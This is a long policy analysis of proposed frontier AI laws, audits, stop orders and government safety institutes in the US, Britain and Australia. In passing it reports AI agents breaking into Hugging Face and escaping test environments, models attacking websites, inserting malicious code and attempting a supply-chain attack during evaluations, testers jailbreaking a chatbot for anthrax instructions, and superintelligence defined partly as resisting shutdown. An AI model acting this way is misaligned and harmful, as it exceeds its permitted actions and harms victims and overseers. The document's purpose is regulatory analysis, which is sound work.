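President Trump has cited competition from China as a reason to speed up AI development. The argument against state regulation is that it slows American developers but not Chinese ones, so the United States eventually loses its lead and much of its influence over how the world uses AI. Even a small delay could matter if the lead is short.

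AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly indicates the American lead over China. If a reporting law delayed every American release by two weeks while work on the next model continued, the lead would shrink by two weeks in total. If developers instead had to stop work during each delay, they would be 20 weeks behind after ten models, which is most of a six-month lead. The existing state duties are much closer to the first case, and a developer that writes its report while testing the model may lose no time.

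China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. The rules mostly concern political content and do little to address loss of control, but they can keep a product off the market, which SB 53 cannot. Chinese companies have become stronger competitors under these rules, though they might have advanced even faster without them. Their progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing a safety framework would make the United States lose its lead.

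SB 53's thresholds exempt smaller models, so a Chinese model like DeepSeek's V3 can reach Californian users without any duties under the law, while a larger American model has to meet all of them. An American company that trained an equally small model would also be exempt, and a Chinese developer above the threshold would be covered if it offered its model in California. Collecting a fine from that developer could be difficult.

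The concern about China applies more strongly to a licensing system or a long pause that only the United States adopted, because either could delay American models for months. The laws now in force could even help the United States in the race. They require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to follow through, and a rival that stole those weights would get the model without paying to train it.

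## Proposals for stronger statutory duties

The state laws leave gaps in incident reporting and auditing, and none of the three frontier acts lets an official shut a model down. Lawmakers have proposed ways to fill these gaps, and some want to go much further. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Audits and incident reports

The least restrictive proposals would require developers to disclose more and let outsiders check them. The main one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its duties would apply once a developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, without anyone first having to show that the model is dangerous.

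The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model. Large developers would also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed it. These duties are close to those in the Illinois act. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

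Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Sunstein recommends this kind of balancing, and it has the same problem here, which is that people disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. The test could also permit large risks. For example, a hypothetical model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $40 billion.

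The bill's reporting duty is broader than those in the state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading is plausible, although the bill does not define "loss of control", and it would have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. But developers would report to the Commerce Department, and the bill would not require them to tell the victim.

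The bill has other weaknesses. A developer must respond in writing to each correction its reviewer recommends, but no clause expressly penalises it for refusing to make one. Officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to a small, efficient model, however capable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially, but the bill does not protect an employee who does so from being fired.

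Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, outlined revisions on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reported that they would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would close the most serious of these gaps. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

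Critics of compulsory audits doubt that auditors would know what to look for. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures. He is right, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department only 180 days to write the minimum requirements. If the requirements were poor, a developer could pass an audit that gave little information about the danger.

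Auditors may also become too close to the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result. A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, but it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A panel advising California's governor suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. That would reduce the pressure more directly, because an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to be hired again.

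### Orders to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but before one was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

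How much evidence the Secretary would need depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. The Secretary could therefore argue that only the risk has to exist now, even if the disaster might be a year away, so strong laboratory results could be enough. A developer would argue for the narrower, everyday meaning of a disaster that is about to happen, and a court would have to decide which applies.

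Anthropic has written a more cautious version. It confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the trigger as a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If Commerce officials found such a risk, they would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

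Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill and said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling it "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

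Going to court might cause only a short delay, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Proving the case is the bigger obstacle. In July OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a government lawyer would have had even less information.

Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved. According to Yeni Şafak, the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whether or not those decisions were justified, Anthropic can reasonably worry that officials would use a safety power to punish it.

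The FRONTIER Act guards against this kind of abuse by making its own procedure the only one that federal officials, including the president, may use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The protection is incomplete because an official could still cite a different reason, such as export control. But the June suspension happened without any frontier statute. In its commentary, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the government needs a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks. The possibility of abuse is therefore a reason to write limits into a stop power, but a weak reason to have no statute.

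California may let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, recommended this power in a report on 18 November, according to CalMatters. Gavin Newsom's executive order of September led to the report. Because officials could act only after the developer refused, the power would not have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done.

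The report also recommends a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a requirement that developers prove they can shut their models down. According to Random Lengths News, which published the governor's announcement, independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

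The panel also recommends a power to limit the use of AI to design AI. This would restrict developers before a particular model had done anything wrong, on the theory that people could lose track of what AI systems are building. The limit would be hard to set because engineers already use AI to write ordinary code. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Requiring that disclosure first would make sense, because officials could then base the limit on what companies actually do.

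In Britain, members of the House of Lords have proposed "last resort" powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. The government rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). This objection is fair for models that run abroad, but weak against a power to shut down a British data centre from which an AI agent is attacking a hospital.

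| Proposal | What would trigger an order | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders |
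| California report | A dangerous system that its developer refuses to contain | State officials |
| Lords amendments | A substantial risk to essential services | The Secretary of State |

A mistaken order could do a lot of harm if businesses and hospitals relied on the model. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by letting the Secretary issue partial orders that block only one group of users or one dangerous use. Acting too late is a harder mistake to repair, especially if the developer has already published the model's weights.

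### Approval before training or release

Licensing requires a developer to satisfy an authority before it goes ahead, whereas a stop order requires the government to find the danger. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal charters both take the licensing approach. Under Jayapal's framework, companies would renew their charters every ten years and the government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI that runs on it, but not both. This rule would force a company like Google to split up, and it seems to have more to do with market power than with safety.

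Jayapal would have Congress itself approve the most valuable companies. An agency with published criteria would be a better judge, since members of Congress lack the expertise and every vote would attract lobbying.

A regulator could ask each applicant for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer would start with a claim such as "releasing this model will not cause a catastrophe" and break it into smaller claims that the regulator could check one at a time. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main arguments a developer could use. The developer could show that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

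It is getting harder to argue that a frontier model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, OpenAI could hardly claim that the model cannot break into company networks. It would have to argue instead that the model's safeguards make it safe, and AISI had switched those off for the test.

A safety case written before training could include little about capabilities, because there would be no model to test. It could describe how the developer will protect the weights, isolate its tests and decide when to stop. These precautions failed before the Hugging Face intrusion, which a licence required only for release would not have covered.

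A licensing law would also have to define which models it covers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill recorded in AGORA, included models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. This definition partly answers Newsom's complaint about specialised models in his veto of SB 1047, but it would not cover specialised models below that threshold.

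The main objection to licensing, familiar from drug regulation, is that nobody sees the benefits of a model that a regulator wrongly rejects. Supporters can reply that deadlines and a narrow scope would limit the loss. Licensing also favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety experts. A revenue threshold would protect small developers only until they became serious competitors, when they would need a licence that their established rivals already had.

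Licensing carries a greater risk of abuse than emergency orders do. Officials must state a danger to issue an emergency order, and the order expires, whereas a licensing authority can delay a company by doing nothing. A legislature could require written criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal. Even so, the laboratory evidence does not yet justify giving officials such a general power.

### Prohibition

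Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development without requiring a finding about any particular model. The pause's end would depend on setting up a federal safety agency, not on learning how to control AI, so it could come too soon, or much too late if a president or Congress delayed setting up the agency.

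According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the abilities to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one of these criteria were enough, the ban might already apply to models on the market, given the Zero Energy results.

Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until several federal safeguards are in place. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

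In September, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill for a similar ban, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It defines superintelligence by its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted by Mondaq. Nobody could safely build a system to check whether it meets that definition, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could go into such a system. Its practical effect would depend largely on what counts as a precursor. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

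The argument for prohibition is strongest for a system nobody knows how to control, because no audit could make it safe and a stop order might come too late. Sobel also argues that AI systems will never again be as weak as they are now, which is a good reason to prepare early. But the evidence that uncontrollable systems are coming is mostly forecasts that vary widely, and a mistaken ban could deny many people a medical treatment.

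A ban in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere carried on, so both bills' sponsors want international agreement. A pause could even help today's leading companies, which could keep selling their existing models while no competitor was allowed to overtake them.

### What Australia and Britain have promised

Australia's ministers announced on 10 November that they would put their AI Standards into law. Companies would have duties on risk, security, outside evaluation and incidents, and would also have to publish safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules. The duties would apply to companies that build frontier models, with no finding of danger required. Ministers have not yet set the threshold, the start date, the penalties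 or the deadline for reporting incidents.

They also have not decided how the government may use what companies report. In October a parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use" protections, which would restrict officials' use of a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore the idea. Without them, a company that searches its records thoroughly could be worse off than one that does not search.

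Britain has promised less. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government is considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help officials identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident. Narayan did not say what evidence would make a law necessary, so nobody can tell whether his condition has been met.

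### Full and floor pre-emption

A federal law with full pre-emption replaces state laws on the same subject, including stricter ones, while one with floor pre-emption sets a minimum that states may exceed.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, covers only disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier acts as the bill's targets. Trahan's November revision would instead set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws.

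The July bill's wording leaves some doubt about its reach. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that its existing duties are not new. The bill's list of subjects also omits shutdown orders and limits on AI-led development. California could perhaps still adopt both, though developers would surely argue in court that they conflict with federal law.

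Supporters of full pre-emption want one set of rules for a national market. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Schruers argued that inconsistent state requirements are hardest on small businesses. This argument applies to AI law in general but much less to frontier statutes, which exempt small companies from most duties and so far differ little from state to state.

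The case for full pre-emption is stronger if California limits AI-led development. Most leading American developers are based there, so one state's legislators would in effect set a limit for the whole country, and voters in other states would have no say.

Supporters of a federal floor want states to be able to respond to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who plans to reintroduce his own AI safety bill, said of a proposed three-year override of state laws that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. His objection applies even more strongly to an override with no end date. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the best state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. The 1965 tobacco law, which stopped states from requiring stronger warnings, is an example of what can go wrong with a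 weak federal standard.

A federal floor seems better than full pre-emption for reporting and audits, where stricter state rules do little damage. Full pre-emption is easier to justify for limits on training, but only if Congress sets a serious standard.

Broad pre-emption also failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Some conservatives oppose broad pre-emption, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the next Senate, short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and their majorities in both houses are too small to override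 a veto without Republican votes.

### One developer under the different texts

Suppose a company has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. In the past year it earned $300 million from AI and spent $1.2 billion on AI research. It sells the model throughout the United States.

The company's revenue is below the state laws' $500 million threshold, so it avoids most of their duties. The FRONTIER Act would classify it as large because it has spent more than $1 billion and had more than $50 million in revenue. After three years at the same level, it would have spent $3.6 billion and had $900 million in revenue, still well below the thresholds for the very large category.

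In June Anthropic proposed another set of thresholds. Its rules would cover models above 10^25 operations whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The table assumes that Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures.

| Text | Does it cover the company? | Main demands |
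|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois acts | Yes, but not as a large developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No, revenue too low for its developer duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a large developer | Registration, safety framework, yearly audit, transparency and incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use; emergency orders possible |
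| Anthropic's draft | Yes, because of its research spending | Testing, safety plan, public reports, outside evaluation, incident reports; a judge could halt the model |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | No, if it offers the model to others, since revenue is under $500 million | None |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Yes, if it is worth $1 billion or more | Approval by Congress; government testing if the system is high-risk |
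| Sanders-Casar bill | Depends on what the model can do and what counts as advanced development | A ban on release, or a pause in development |
| Australia's AI Standards | Undecided, and only if it operates there | Six duties, including a published framework and outside evaluation |

The revenue test makes the biggest difference. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also count research spending, so they match the danger better than the state laws do. But under the FRONTIER Act, a company with billions from investors and less than $50 million in revenue would not count as large. It would count under Anthropic's test, because high spending alone is enough.

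### Why developers now ask for a law

Developers have several reasons to want a federal statute. A company that spends months on safety tests can lose customers to a rival that does not, and a statute puts the same duty on both. A single federal law could also replace a growing number of state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has described another route to a national standard, "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws before Congress acts. The reporter Rebecca Kern expects a federal bill based on those state laws to meet less resistance, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape them.

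Some executives also say they are frightened. Yeni Şafak quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as warning in September that unchecked development could allow automated systems to seize control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. The forecast is extraordinary and may be wrong. It is also in tension with his company's October draft, which would have required officials to prove an imminent danger to a judge.

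The October draft was more cautious than Anthropic's position four months earlier. In June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted by The Next Web, whereas the draft required the danger to be imminent. Anthropic had also said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak considers the draft's pre-emption of state law inconsistent with this, but the two conflict only if the draft is too weak to count as a strong law, as safety advocates complained it was.

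Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic delayed a bipartisan Senate bill. According to unnamed sources, the company wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the draft, in which Anthropic accepts extensive process duties and tries to limit officials' power to stop a model.

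A company that drafts its own regulation has a conflict of interest. It also knows things legislators need to know, such as which tests are practical and how long they take. Legislators can use that knowledge to write the reporting and audit rules without letting the company decide how much proof the government needs to stop one of the company's models.

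## The case for a government AI safety institute

A government can check a developer's claims for itself only if it employs people who can test the developer's models. An AI safety institute is a public body that employs such people and advises ministers on what they find. Britain founded its institute, AISI, in 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Australia planned to launch its own institute in early 2026.

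### What an institute does

Testing before release is the best-known part of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Testers also test models again after release, because developers keep changing the models and their safeguards.

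Safety institutes develop methods and study which safeguards work. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but someone who trained the models further might be able to undo it. A legislature considering whether to require such filtering would want to know that.

Safety institutes also advise ministers. In late November, AISI's two directors used *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) to brief the prime minister on the growing risks. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked them to publish the letter and wants the institute to propose international standards before the next G20 meeting.

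Institutes can also investigate incidents, and AISI has had to investigate one of its own. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. In October it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unapproved supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that other people install. Public testers can lose control of a model just as developers can, so a law on containing dangerous tests should cover both, and someone outside the institute should investigate when its tests go wrong.

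### Britain, the United States and Australia

AISI has by far the most money. Reporter.gr puts its annual budget at about £66 million, out of £240 million that the government allotted in 2025. CAISI has received $10 million a year for the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Australian government promised A$29.9 million to launch its institute, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is roughly a quarter of AISI's annual budget.

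| Institute | Money | Legal basis | Power to compel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | About £66 million a year | Research organisation inside a government department | None |
| America's CAISI | $10 million a year | Office within the Commerce Department's standards agency | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to launch | Government policy | None, though planned standards would make companies allow independent evaluation |

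Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, but adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to them. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

The White House has also weakened CAISI without asking Congress. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after three months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November officials had renamed the center and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's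 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

### Evidence that developers do not control

The main argument for an institute is that, without one, developers supply most of the evidence a legislature would use to decide whether to regulate them. Even an honest developer may overlook a weakness in its own model. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

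A second reason, for governments outside the United States, is that they do not want to rely on companies' claims or classified American assessments, according to the think tank CEPA. When Anthropic first restricted access to Claude Mythos, AISI was the only non-American body that could examine it, and it published an evaluation within a week.

An institute is also useful to sceptics of regulation, since its tests can produce reassuring results. It is cheap too, since even AISI costs somewhat less than $100 million a year.

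Funding an institute does little for lawmaking if the legislature never sees the results. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. AISI still publishes, but Parliament has had trouble meeting with it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess.

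A statute could deal with much of this without giving an institute any power over companies. It could require the institute to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, and to give evidence to legislators on request, and it could set a fixed term for the director. The American record is a strong argument for such a statute, because without one a president who dislikes an institute's findings can silence it.

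Two proposals in Congress would put CAISI in law. H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would give it $20 million a year. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that month would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would also have overseen the duties that the draft placed on large developers. The draft's $100 million a year is ten times the current budget. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the center would eventually need about that much, which is close to what Britain spends.

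### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August, AI minister Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, but within weeks that access looked much less secure.

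Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, wrote to Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

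On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

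On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had changed its mind after he lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report relayed by LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

Reports disagree on whether the American measure was a ban, as LBC calls it, or a request, as Politico described it. It is also unclear whether the measure was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not name every model that AISI could now test, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" cannot count on any arrangement being permanent. In July Byrne had already told him that the United States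 had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

### What a British statute could have changed

Parliament cannot make an American company hand over a model kept in America, but it can set conditions for doing business in Britain. For example, it could forbid companies to sell a frontier model there until AISI has tested it. Australia's planned standards would work similarly.

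Such a condition would probably not have affected Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It might have helped with the models released on 22 September. The White House had reportedly made a request, not an order, so a duty under British law would have given the companies a good reason to refuse. But the American government could have replied with export controls, as it did in June, and the companies would then have had to keep their new models out of Britain.

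Britain too would have suffered from refusing to admit untested models, because its cyber defenders would have lost access to the newest tools while attackers elsewhere might still have had them. Government staff have used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed, and ministers want to do much more of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Britain also has less bargaining power than larger markets. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that it lacks the American government's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

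A statute would work better against a company that prefers not to cooperate. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, for example, a Commons committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. No foreign government is known to have blocked access in that case, so a legal duty might have been enough to secure it.

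Parliament could also require companies that sell models in Britain to give AISI their own test results and a version of each model without safeguards. AISI can already buy ordinary access, but that does not show what someone who stole the model could do with it. A statute could also cover work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London, though its American parent could move sensitive projects elsewhere. A British access law would therefore be worth having, but in September it could not have replaced the minister's lobbying. An American law would do far more, because it could cover most of the leading developers.

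### Who should test and who should enforce

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) advises but has no statutory powers. Developers can speak freely to it because it cannot fine them, and it can change its methods without waiting for new rules. But a developer can also refuse testing, or allow it and ignore the findings. The government has shown little interest in going further. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. The minister's answer did not mention any and said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

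The campaign group ControlAI proposed in 2025 that AISI become an independent regulator with enforcement powers. This would keep scarce experts together, and the people deciding about a model would be the ones who had tested it. American car regulation works roughly this way, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration setting standards, running crash tests and publishing the data. But its testers can buy a car from a dealer, whereas AISI needs a developer to supply an unreleased model and explain how it works. Developers might say much less to testers who could punish them. A body that had approved a model might also be slow to publish evidence that the approval was a mistake.

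Australia plans to keep its existing institute separate from the new regulator, which the institute would advise, according to iTnews. The Commons business committee wants the same separation in Britain. Under its proposal, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and AISI would supply the evidence. A separate regulator could order independent checks of a developer's claims, pause dangerous training or tests, and delay or forbid a release, the Society for Computers & Law reports.

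This looks like the best of the public designs, although it is hard to decide how much the institute should tell the regulator. If it passes on everything it learns, developers will treat the two as one body, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator will make decisions without the best evidence. The statute would have to specify what the institute must report, such as a capability above a set threshold, and what it may keep in confidence. The regulator would also need some experts to understand the reports, and A$29.9 million will not pay for many.

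### Private auditors

Governments could instead license private auditors and have developers pay for them. Private firms can offer higher salaries than a ministry, and several firms could work at once. Under the June draft in Congress, licensed auditors would have visited large developers every six months with full access to company records, staff and systems, which is more access than any public institute has.

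Auditors may not be able to stay independent of the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that METR itself faces "soft pressure" because auditors want the labs "to continue to work with us". This admission is good evidence that the pressure exists, since it goes against METR's own interest. It is harder to establish whether the pressure changes findings. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion let concern about future invitations influence some of their drafting, and the effect could be larger for a firm that depends on fees from three or four developers.

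Voluntary arrangements make this worse because, as the Associated Press points out, companies can limit what an evaluator sees or stop using that evaluator. California's expert panel wants the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of any who are not independent enough. It also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing service, according to CalMatters. The surcharge seems unwise while audits are voluntary, because it would make them more expensive.

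Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what government testers are for if companies hire outside evaluators. One answer is that auditors need testing methods, and those for AI agents are still poor. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking can record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. A public institute has more reason than a private firm to develop a better test and give it away. It could also repeat a sample of the private audits, which would make it riskier for an auditor to be lenient with a client. Private auditors would then do most of the routine checking, leaving public testers to concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities.

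### Duplication, staff and capture

Some opponents say existing regulators can oversee AI. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a former member of the Conservative government argued for giving them shared principles instead of creating a single AI regulator, and wanted safety balanced against growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The speaker praised AISI, so the objection was to a new enforcer, not to public testing. But Ritchie and colleagues report that the government's own 2021 AI strategy listed inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of leaving AI to each sector's regulator. A regulator limited to frontier models would add little to that overlap, because no existing regulator examines those models before they reach its sector.

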